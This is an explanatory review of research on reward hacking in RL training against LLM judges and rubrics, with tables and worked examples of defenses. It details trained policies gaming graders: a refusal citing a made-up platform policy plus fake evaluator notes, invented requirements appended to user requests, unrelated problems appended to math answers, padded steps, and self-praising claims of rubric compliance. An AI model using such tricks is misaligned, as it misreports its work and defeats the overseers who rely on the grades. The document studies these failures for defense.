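When trained against judges that didn't reason, all three policies showed the usual sign of reward hacking. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either, in a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B and the largest of these judges.

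With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose, which would normally count as success. This result was hard to predict from the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers, because the 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the reference judge slightly more (87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (85.9).

### Why the scores rose suddenly

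The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers infer that the policies had probably found an effective strategy after enough exploration. They read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that all of them used the same strategy rather than better writing.

GRPO helps explain why such a discovery would cause a jump. Suppose seven answers in a group score 5 and an eighth, which uses the new strategy, scores 9. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. GRPO reinforces each answer that uses the strategy most strongly while the strategy is still rare. Once half the group uses it, each of those answers gets only +1, but by then the policy produces it regularly.

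The strategy also had several parts, some of which may have been useless alone. A plain refusal to write an essay, for example, would presumably score badly. If the parts raised the score only in combination, the policy would have had to produce them together by chance before training could reinforce them, which could take hundreds of steps. The paper does not trace when each part first appeared, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

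### A refusal that the judge approved

The Llama policy had learned to refuse. It wrote that a platform policy forbade the request, added a line that seemed to mark the end of its response, and then wrote what looked like an evaluator's notes. The notes included approval of the refusal and a quote from a made-up policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

In the paper's example, the user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits to change to become successful. Nothing forbids such an essay, but the reference judge's reasoning treated the invented policy as real and called the refusal correct. The judge considered the rule that an answer should contain exactly what the user asked for, and set it aside because the essay was supposedly forbidden. It found no adversarial content and gave the answer a 9.

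The judge's written instructions had not changed, but it graded the answer on whether the refusal was correct, gave a clear reason and offered alternatives. It should have graded mainly on whether the answer was a good essay on habits. In the notation used earlier, the weight p(c | x, y) moved from a criterion that the answer failed completely to one that it appeared to meet.

This case is best classified as criteria shift, although the judge also had to believe a falsehood. "If a rule forbids the request, the answer should refuse" is a reasonable criterion, and someone who knew only the task would accept it. The policy therefore only had to give the judge false evidence that this criterion applied.

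After finding the strategy, the researchers tried to get the reference judge to detect it. They changed the format, content and structure of the judge's prompt, described the pattern to look for, and added rules to the system prompt, which models are supposed to treat as more authoritative. The judge still failed to detect the strategy, although OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with such manipulation in mind. The paper reports no success rates for the different prompts, so it isn't clear whether any of them helped a little.

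The small judges seem to have learned some of the reference judge's mistakes by imitating its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit a small judge could also exploit the reference judge. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge dropped only slightly, from 85.9 to 85.1. But the reference judge's scores for policies trained against these judges fell in the familiar way.

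The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, was not directly involved in training the policies, but the training judges had learned from its reasoning, so it was not independent of them. A rising reference score is weak evidence of better answers when the reference and training judges may share a flaw. In this case, someone had to read the outputs to find the problem.

### Requirements that the user never set

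The second policy is more relevant to the central question. Yixin Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with a pairwise reasoning judge built on Qwen3-8B. This judge matched the reference judge's choice on 94.8% of test pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Comparing so many pairs made training take about six times as long, so the researchers treat this as an initial experiment.

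This policy did attempt the task, but then restated the user's request with extra requirements that its answer already met. It surrounded the restated request with many lines suggesting that the text had ended, and with repeated claims that the answer was correct and complete.

One user, for instance, asked for a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every 10 seconds. The policy wrote a script, then presented a longer version of the request with added requirements for particular headings, a fixed list of software packages, a specific last word and the exact script it had just written. No other model had seen these requirements, so no other answer could have met them.

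GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, compared this output with an answer from OpenAI's o3-mini. As instructed, GPT-4.1 first wrote its own answer, using the policy's script and the format the policy had demanded. It then listed seven "User Requirements", all taken from the policy's additions. The list mentioned a Python script but neither the video nor the 10-second interval. GPT-4.1 marked o3-mini's answer down for missing the headings and the last word, and judged the policy's answer significantly better.

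The winning script calls a screenshot function that the video library it uses doesn't appear to have, so it may not work. GPT-4.1 still judged the answer exactly correct, because it was checking the script against a requirement to contain that same script.

This is the clearest example of criteria shift among these cases. After reading the answers, the judge listed what it was looking for. The items came from one of those answers, and the verdict followed from the list. It is also partly a case of a substituted task, because the judge misread what the user had asked. The two overlap here because a longer request brings more criteria.

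Invented requirements are especially powerful in a pairwise comparison, because a rival will fail nearly every demand that it has never seen. Suppose the invented requirements make up a share w of the grade, the policy's answer meets all of them, and its rival meets none. If the rival leads by d on the genuine criteria, the policy's answer wins whenever

w > d / (1 + d)

If the rival answer leads by 0.6, the policy's answer wins when the invented requirements carry more than 37.5% of the weight. Even if the rival is perfect and the policy's answer is worthless (d = 1), just over half the weight is enough.

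The paper prints only one such judgment by GPT-4.1, though the researchers describe the behavior as a tendency. They also do not show what the training judge wrote. That judge may have accepted the invented requirements, as GPT-4.1 did, or the claims of correctness may have influenced it more. Grading the same scripts without the added requirements would help separate these effects, but the paper reports no such test.

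### Both strategies worked on a public benchmark

GPT-4.1 made that comparison for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing prompts, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline, and 500 hard prompts, mostly programming and mathematics, with o3-mini as the baseline. A score of 50% means the model does as well as the baseline. The table gives scores with "style control", an adjustment meant to reduce the influence of style.

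| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with the pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

Two policies with only 8 billion parameters scored about as well on creative writing as some of the strongest models of 2025, and GPT-4.1 rated both policies' answers above its own. Without style control, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, higher than any other model in the comparison.

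The policy that refused did much worse on hard prompts than on creative writing. The judging instructions may be part of the reason, since they require GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing the other two on hard prompts but not on creative writing. A judge that has just answered a question may be less likely to accept that answering is forbidden. The prompts also differ in subject, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Writing an answer first did not protect GPT-4.1 against the other policy, because it answered the altered request, as the screenshot example shows.

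The policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level. The researchers suggest that the starting models explain the difference, but they did not test this. For instance, a model that rarely refuses harmless requests might never find the first strategy. The results show that a policy can learn to change a judge's standard, but they do not show that training against a reasoning judge usually has this effect.

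### Getting the judge to grade another problem

The substituted task appeared in mathematics. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained judges to check a solution step by step and then say whether it is correct, without access to the right answer. They used these judges to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, with the judge's final yes or no as the reward.

In runs that didn't restrict the solution's format, the policy learned to attempt the question, often unsuccessfully, and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The correct answer to one question, about how long a walk would take, was 204 minutes. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½. The judge gave the whole response full reward.

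With the judges that checked each step, the average training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With a judge that gave only a verdict, a similar collapse happened at about step 400. Accuracy on separate mathematics tests dropped to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the judge was evaluating the appended problem. They do not include its written checks, but the explanation fits the outputs.

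The judge still assessed whether the mathematics was correct, but it applied this criterion to a different problem, so this is a substituted task and not criteria shift. As a simple remedy, a program gave zero reward to any solution that had more than one final answer or any text after the final answer. With this rule, the policy trained with the best judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.5% before reinforcement learning and 43.9% for a policy trained with the correct answers.

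The same experiments produced another kind of hacking that has more in common with criteria shift. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the judge marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

Each step the policy writes gives the judge one more item to check, so the policy controls how many items there are. It learned to split simple operations into many small steps. In the paper's example, its solution to a number-base problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270, although both versions reached the same correct answer.

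Suppose a 19-step solution contains five mistakes. Its step score is 14/19, or 0.74. If the policy adds 20 trivial, correct steps, the score becomes 34/39, or 0.87, and the reward rises by about 0.05 even though all five mistakes remain. The easy steps reduce the weight of the hard ones, as the trivial program did in the earlier example. A fixed formula sets the weights here, so the policy changed what the judge checked without influencing any choice the judge made.

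Another formula mistakenly rewarded short solutions by dividing the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting its whole solution into a single step. In both versions, the policy changed the list of items in whichever way increased its reward.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

Fooling the grader seems to be more common than the other two. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. One model wrote a rubric from the prompt, and a second checked the answer against each criterion. The reward was 1 if the answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

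Early in their experiments, the policy began to state in its answers that it had followed all the instructions. When a teacher asked for a few jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, the policy explained after each joke which requirements the joke met. It then revised the set, repeated it and praised it again. The rubric came from the prompt alone, so these remarks could only have fooled the grader applying it, like the claims of compliance that Liu and Wang found.

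He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The judge then also checked whether the response was clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and whether it was complete, not cut off mid-sentence. The researchers report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is qualitative, because they compare sample answers but don't count how often the claims appeared with and without the new criteria.

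Three differences may explain why this worked when Yixin Liu and colleagues had no success with warnings. Their warning was one of several general rules behind a single score, and the judge could decide that it didn't apply. In *AdvancedIF*, the grader had to answer a separate question about self-evaluation, and a "no" to any question reduced the reward to zero. The tricks also differed, since a note that praises a set of jokes is easier to recognize than a refusal that cites a policy, which looks like something a well-behaved model might write. Finally, He and colleagues trained the policy with the new criteria in place, whereas the warnings were added after the policy had perfected its strategy. No experiment has compared these explanations.

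They also trained the grader on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They report that policies trained against the original grader were more prone to hacking, so part of the improvement may come from the better grader rather than the two criteria.

### How much claims of correctness can inflate a score

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect of such claims. It compared two ways of preparing a policy before reinforcement learning with rubrics. In the first, the policy imitated complete answers by a larger teacher model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximize its score. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The training judge was Qwen3-32B, and the rubrics came with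 the datasets.

On science questions, the policies prepared by imitation increasingly described good answers instead of giving them. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, one policy generated a statement that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, covered the full derivation and met the rubric. This response received a perfect score. A policy prepared by the second method gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

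After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers searched the responses for phrases that claimed correctness or mentioned the rubric. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, but it now had to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each content criterion. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or contained only a heading or a request for an answer.

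| | Prepared by imitation | Prepared by on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original mean score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Mean score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The first policy lost more than half of its score. Only the flagged responses could lose credit, and they lost about 0.57 each on average. The judge's second reading caused nearly all of the drop, reducing the mean to 0.422 on its own.

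The rubrics and their weights were the same both times, so none of this inflation came from criteria shift. The case shows how much a fooled grader can inflate scores even when no answer can influence the rubric.

The regrading may have been too strict, because a judge that has to quote evidence might reject some content that deserved credit. The second policy's stable score does not rule this out, since only 1.7% of its responses went through the stricter process. Still, these errors would have to be very large to account for a drop from 0.830 to 0.404. The regrading may also have missed exaggerated claims that the phrase search did not catch.

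The inflation was more severe in some models than in others. On held-out science questions, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade every response under similarly strict rules. The 7-billion-parameter policies from the two methods differed little, scoring 0.815 and 0.829.

A policy's starting habits seem to influence which tricks it learns. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the teacher's answers contained claims of success, which the policy copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. When they removed the instruction to maximize the score and asked the teacher only for a complete answer, the policy instead learned to write outlines that told the reader what to discuss or provide. One outline, on why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, earned all 30 points without giving the explanation or numerical example it called for. After 896 steps, a search for such outlines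 flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Training with a generative judge does not always lead to self-praise. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared two creative-writing policies, one trained with a scalar reward model and the other with a generative judge. The explanations and praise that the judge-trained policy added to its writing were about a seventh as long on average as the other policy's (58 against 417), and shorter than those of a model trained only on examples (125). The two policies were also trained with different reinforcement learning methods, so the judge may not account for the whole difference.

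### No direct test with a judge that writes rubrics

None of the training judges in these cases wrote an explicit rubric for each answer. Yixin Liu and colleagues gave some judges written rubrics, but the reference judge had produced those from the prompt alone. GPT-4.1's list of requirements comes closest to a rubric based on the answer, but GPT-4.1 had not been asked for a rubric and wrote the list only after training had ended.

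A direct experiment would train a policy against a judge that writes its criteria after reading the answer, then measure whether the criteria become easier for the policy's answers to meet. A search of recent work found no such experiment, although several systems are close enough to this setup that their developers could run one.

*RARE* (2026) revises its rubrics during training. When a criterion no longer separates the policy's current answers, the system replaces it with one that targets the remaining differences in quality, then rescores the same answers before the policy learns from them. An answer can therefore affect a criterion that helps determine its own reward. The system keeps every criterion that still separates the answers, which limits how much the rubric can change in one revision. But *RARE* reports no test of whether the policy learns to influence the replacements.

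*EvoRubric* goes further by training a single model both to answer questions and to write new criteria. Each update changes both abilities, and the model uses the answers to learn which criteria to add. If it began to favor criteria that suited its own style, it could earn more reward for both its answers and its criteria. A set of base rubrics, the grader and a component that checks new criteria stay fixed throughout training. This should make such drift harder, but nobody appears to have measured whether it occurs.

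Other systems, such as *EvoRubrics* (2026) and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), train a policy and a rubric writer together but show the writer only the question, so the wording of an answer cannot change the rubric that grades it. The policy might still influence later rubrics. Joint training in *EvoRubrics* is meant to keep the rubrics informative as the policy changes, so the policy's current answers can affect which criteria the rubric writer learns to include later. That influence would be slower and less specific than the kind GPT-4.1 showed, and detecting it would require tracking the rubrics over many training steps.

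Updating criteria during training can also be a defense. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes systems that find new criteria by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers, so a trick that works now may later lower the score. It criticizes these systems for reacting only to behavior the policy has already shown. Because the new criteria depend partly on the policy's answers, the policy may also be able to influence them.

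## Does fixing the rubric before the judge sees the answer solve the problem?

Psychologists have tested this defense on people. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had participants evaluate men and women for jobs such as police chief. Some applicants had a formal education, and others had experience on the street. Participants changed their view of what the job required, rating education as more important when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it, though they did not credit men and women with different strengths. When participants committed to their hiring criteria before learning an applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

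In the notation used earlier, the participants left the marks s unchanged and shifted the weights p toward whatever qualifications the favored applicant had. A judge model could also commit in advance, by writing its rubric before it receives an answer. But unlike the applicants, a trained model has had thousands of attempts to learn what sways an evaluator. The participants seem to have kept to the criteria they had chosen, but a judge model may not keep to its rubric.

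### What the commitment requires

The model must write the rubric in a separate call whose input contains no answer. As with EvalPlanner's plans, telling a model that already has the answers to write the rubric first would not be enough. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a separate call as a baseline, giving the model only the user's prompt and asking for four to seven yes-or-no questions about a response. The model first identifies the type of task, then sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail. The instructions forbid it to invent details about any candidate response. A second call then compares the answers using the finished questions.

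The developer also has to store the rubric and use it for every answer to the same prompt. Otherwise, the judge may apply different criteria to two answers by chance.

The hardest requirement is that the grader apply the stored rubric as written. Let ρ be the rubric, and let q(c | y, ρ) be the weight that the grader actually gives criterion c after reading answer y. The criteria shift between y and y′ is then

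Σ_c [q(c | y′, ρ) − q(c | y, ρ)] s(c, y′)

Fixing ρ guarantees that this is zero only if the grader's weights do not depend on the answer. In the example of accuracy and tone, the stored rubric gives accuracy a weight of 0.8, so the less accurate answer y′ loses 0.42 to 0.50. If the grader reads the friendly y′ and then treats accuracy as half the grade, the score of y′ rises to 0.60 and it wins, even though the rubric's text is unchanged. The same reversal happens whenever the grader lowers accuracy's weight below two-thirds.

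Judges sometimes depart from the rubrics they are given. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, gave judges rubrics written by people and examined the verdicts that were still wrong. One rubric required a complete, usable replacement for a function in a computer program. The judge noted that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. In another case, both answers met every criterion, so the judge broke the tie with a criterion of its own, "healthy hydration practices". *RubricBench* presents these as typical kinds of failure but doesn't report how often they occur.

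Some prompts even have the judge set priorities among the criteria. To build *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues had the judge first name the most important objective criterion in the rubric and then treat it as a "gatekeeper". The judge is comparing two responses, so they can affect which criterion it names. The prompt limits the choice to criteria that the judge can verify without opinion, such as a word limit, but a rubric may contain several of those.

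The judge could not make these choices if it marked each criterion separately and a program applied the weights, as in one of Gunjal and colleagues' designs. If two answers meet every criterion, they tie, and a GRPO group in which all the answers tie produces no update. That wastes some computation but is better than training on a criterion the judge made up to break the tie. The separate marks can still be wrong, as the criterion-reversal test showed.

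### A fixed rubric in training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests rubrics written in advance. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a rubric for each prompt from the user's instruction and the general judging rules. Yixin Liu and colleagues gave these rubrics to judges built on Qwen3-14B, which scored answers without reasoning first. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect.

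| Judge | Without rubrics | With rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, not tuned for judging | 41.73 | 60.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned on the reference judge's scores | 87.82 | 89.72 |

The rubrics increased the untuned judge's agreement with the reference judge a great deal and the tuned judge's a little. Some of this gain was to be expected, since the reference judge had written its own criteria into the rubrics. With rubrics, the tuned judge agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.34).

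Fixing the rubric before the judge sees the answer is not enough to prevent reward hacking. When the researchers trained policies against the tuned judge with such rubrics, that judge's scores rose while the reference judge's scores fell, much as they had without rubrics.

The result is harder to interpret as a test of criteria shift. The judge gave a single score from 0 to 9, so it could have skipped criteria or changed how much each one counted. Reference scores could fall either because the policies changed how the judge weighed the rubric or because they fooled it on criteria that it applied faithfully.

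Yixin Liu and colleagues also did not combine reasoning judges with rubrics. The policies that invented a rule against the user's request, or added requirements to it, had trained against reasoning judges without rubrics, so it is unknown whether a fixed rubric would have blocked either strategy. It might well have made both harder. A rubric written from the request for an essay on habits would presumably include criteria for habits and length, and a refusal would meet neither. To reward the refusal, a judge that marked each criterion separately would have to give several plainly false marks, whereas a judge that gave one overall score would only have to decide that the criteria don't apply.

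### Does the judge become less accurate?

Even if a fixed rubric blocks criteria shift, developers may not want one that makes the judge worse at recognizing good answers. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such a drop in accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers. Qwen3-8B was right 57.04% of the time with no rubric and 50.63% of the time when it first wrote a rubric from the question alone.

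Specialized training didn't remove the problem. Rubric-ARM trains a rubric writer and a judge together, but its judge scored 62.01% by itself and 60.79% with that writer's rubrics. On the older RewardBench, the rubrics lowered the judge's accuracy from 85.46% to 79.37%. The scores of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed little when it used its own rubrics, rising 0.4 points on RewardBench 2 and falling 1.7 on RewardBench.

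Yue and colleagues sampled 200 of Qwen3-8B's failures in each domain of RewardBench 2 and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify them by cause. The rubric lacked a needed criterion in 34.2% of cases, and its criteria were misaligned or too rigid in 24.1%. The researchers say these failures occurred mainly because the rubric writer couldn't see the answers and so couldn't anticipate what would distinguish them.

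That explanation is plausible, but their results suggest that the ability of the model writing the rubric also matters. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics for Qwen3-8B, also from the question alone, overall accuracy was 57.01%, practically the same as with no rubric. Accuracy on precise instructions rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, but accuracy on safety fell from 69.6% to 53.4%. A model can copy a word limit from the prompt into the rubric, but it may fail to require a refusal when the prompt asks for something harmful.

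*RubricBench* found the same weakness in safety, but its other results favor response-blind rubrics. Its 1,147 pairs of answers come from existing benchmarks. Two annotators and a senior reviewer wrote a rubric for each prompt from the instruction alone. The table shows how often judges picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
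| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The judges' own rubrics were also response-blind, and they improved accuracy in every row. *RubricBench* deliberately favors pairs in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, and a list of requirements is especially useful against such distractions. A judge's first impression is usually right on more ordinary pairs, so a mediocre rubric can overturn more correct verdicts there. This could explain much of the disagreement with *Beyond Rubrics*, though no study has tested the same rubrics on both kinds of pairs.

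Human-written rubrics, whose writers also could not see the answers, raised accuracy by another 22 to 28 points. Rubrics written without seeing the answers can therefore be very good, at least for prompts like these. Models write worse rubrics because they often misjudge what the task requires.

For instance, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. The rubric writer could have noticed the missing rate from the question alone.

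More computation did not help the models write better rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Depending on the method, generated rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the human-written criteria, and more than half of the generated criteria matched no human-written criterion.

However, people can't write a rubric for every training prompt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, calls expert rubrics the bottleneck. It notes that models have written worse rubrics than experts, but that they did so without a reference solution to work from. It is not yet clear whether expert review could close the gap at a reasonable cost.

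Retrieval is a way to bring in human knowledge that takes less effort. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model that writes the new one. The resulting scores correlated better with scores from human-written rubrics than simple prompting's scores did, but the correlation was still moderate, at most 0.545. The search uses the question, so a policy can't influence it through its answers.

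### Learning from answers that the policy did not write

A rubric writer can also study answers from other models and finish the rubric before the policy's answers exist. Fu and colleagues showed that even one sample answer from the rubric writer's own model improves accuracy. Two other studies use several strong answers to refine the rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses no outside answers. Instead, a model generates and edits its own answers to the question and compares them in pairs.

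In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start from eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model reads the question and the samples, then proposes criteria. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The system discards criteria that overlap or that favor a weak model's output over a strong model's, and it stops after rejecting 15 proposals. It then weights the criteria so that closely related ones don't count too heavily as a group.

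The table gives the accuracy of two judges, in percent, on JudgeBench and on the human preferences in PPE.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Sample answers plus refinement | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

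Rubrics written from the prompt alone did worse than no rubric in all four columns. On JudgeBench they did worse than guessing, which suggests that ties were again part of the problem. Adding sample answers recovered most of the loss, but only the refined rubrics did better than no rubric in every column.

Good samples from a different model were more useful to GPT-4o as a judge than samples resembling the answers under comparison. GPT-4o had written both answers in every JudgeBench pair used here, yet its accuracy was 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone and 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone. The quality of the samples also mattered, since accuracy fell to 60.3% when a much smaller Llama model replaced Gemini. This helps a developer who wants to keep the policy's answers out of the process.

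Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why strong samples should matter in training. If training maximizes a reward r with a penalty β for drifting from the starting model π₀, the ideal result is a policy that gives each answer with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.95 gets about 90 times as much extra weight as one that scores 0.50, so training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. It does little harm if the rubric ranks poor answers in the wrong order, but it will push the policy toward the wrong answers if it doesn't separate excellent answers from good ones, or from ones that only look excellent.

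In their method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. It then compares two strong answers and adds or sharpens criteria to separate them. In later rounds, it compares the two answers in the pool that rank highest under the current rubric. In one medical case, two good answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the finished rubrics. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers over Qwen3-8B's, and the trained model's score on HealthBench.

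| Rubrics used in training | General prompts | Health | Finance | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

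GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Training with the most refined rubrics also produced the best scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians.

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, improved early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

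Neither method lets the policy influence the criteria, provided that the samples come from other models and the rubric stays fixed. Developers could easily lose this protection by accident if they drew the samples from the current policy to save money, because its tendencies could then shape the rubric. The weights that Shen and colleagues use create a less obvious risk because they depend on how criterion scores vary together across a set of answers. If the policy produced those answers, it could affect the weights even when the criteria stayed the same.

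### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, argue that any fixed rubric will eventually be exploited, and revise theirs throughout training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a good answer to each prompt, called the anchor. At every training step, a judge compares the anchor with the highest-scoring answer from the model being trained. If the model's answer seems to exploit a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that violates a prohibition gets no reward. If the judge finds no exploit, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a new or sharper criterion.

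In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The policy wrote Python code. The trick was obvious next to the anchor, a script for an announcer, and the judge added a rule against programming scripts.

The judge recognizes exploits much better when it has an anchor. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of its decisions with an anchor and 67.1% without one. Over 300 training steps, a policy trained with fixed rubrics did best at about step 100 and then got worse, measured by how often Gemini 3 Pro preferred its answers to the anchors. Only the policy trained with *CARE* kept improving, and it ended with a win rate of 47%.

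*CARE*, however, gives the policy back some influence, because the policy's own best answer helps determine the next version of the rubric. This is clearest when the judge looks for differences in quality, since it may turn an advantage of either answer into a criterion, even one that only the policy's answer has. Suppose the policy has begun to end its answers with a box of key points. If the judge considers the box a real advantage, later answers to that prompt will earn credit for having one. The anchor limits this, because the judge always has a good answer without the box for comparison. But the high agreement among reviewers concerns the decisions about exploits, not the criteria that come from differences in quality.

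An answer might not be able to change its own grade. According to the paper, a revised rubric takes effect when its prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later. With that delay, GRPO can't directly reinforce an answer for meeting a criterion it led to, and can only reward similar answers later. But the paper's pseudocode uses the revised rubric in the policy update, which would let an answer influence the criteria for its own group. Developers of similar systems should check when a revised rubric takes effect.

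*CARE* also tested a version that only looked for differences in quality and never repaired exploits. It improved quickly, peaked at around step 200 and then declined. The paper suggests that flawed criteria had accumulated, but doesn't establish whether they came from the original rubrics or from the revisions. If they came from the revisions, the policy's own answers may have helped to create them.

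### Guidance for a whole domain

In response to the failures of blind rubrics, Yue and colleagues developed Eval-Skill, which replaces the separate rubric for each question with one set of instructions for a whole domain, such as factual accuracy or mathematics. The instructions contain a workflow for comparing answers and setting priorities, along with principles for particular situations. The method needs about 100 examples with known correct verdicts. It generates several workflows, keeps those that help the judge most on the examples, adds principles and tests the results again.

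With these instructions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 57.04% to 70.48%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 68.27% to 86.78%. The instructions have to suit the domain. Qwen3-8B judged factual accuracy correctly 52% of the time with no instructions, but only about 41% of the time with the instructions for judging whether answers stay on topic. On pairs of HealthBench answers, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved noticeably.

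The policy cannot change the instructions, which stay the same for every answer in the domain. But they are too general to settle what a particular question requires, so the judge decides that while reading the answers, and may also have to decide which conditional rules apply. A domain rule that puts accuracy first would limit how far a friendly tone could shift the weights, but it would not make a judge of the chest-pain answers check for advice to call emergency services. Eval-Skill therefore leaves the policy more influence than a fixed rubric does, but probably less than a judge that writes its criteria freely. Yue and colleagues tested it on choosing the best of eight answers, but not in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit the choices left to the judge.

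### Letting the judge reject the rubric

Another defense is to let the judge ignore bad rubrics. Permission alone doesn't seem to work well, since Yue and colleagues told their judges to treat the rubric only as an AI-generated reference, and it still misled them. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) trained a judge to decide when to ignore the rubric. The judge first labels the rubric as helpful or misleading, and if the label is "misleading", it judges the answers again without a rubric.

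The training data came from sampling 16 rubrics for each pair of answers and measuring how much each rubric moved a judge toward or away from the correct verdict. The most helpful rubric and the most misleading one became a training pair. The rubric writer learned to produce rubrics like the helpful one, and the judge learned to distinguish helpful rubrics from misleading ones.

When nine in ten rubrics in a test were good, a judge built on Qwen3-8B that could not reject rubrics was right 73% of the time. When nine in ten were bad, its accuracy fell to 52%. The *C2* judge's accuracy fell only from 76% to 70%. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics into good and bad partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the other one, so the test exaggerates how clearly good and bad rubrics differ in practice.

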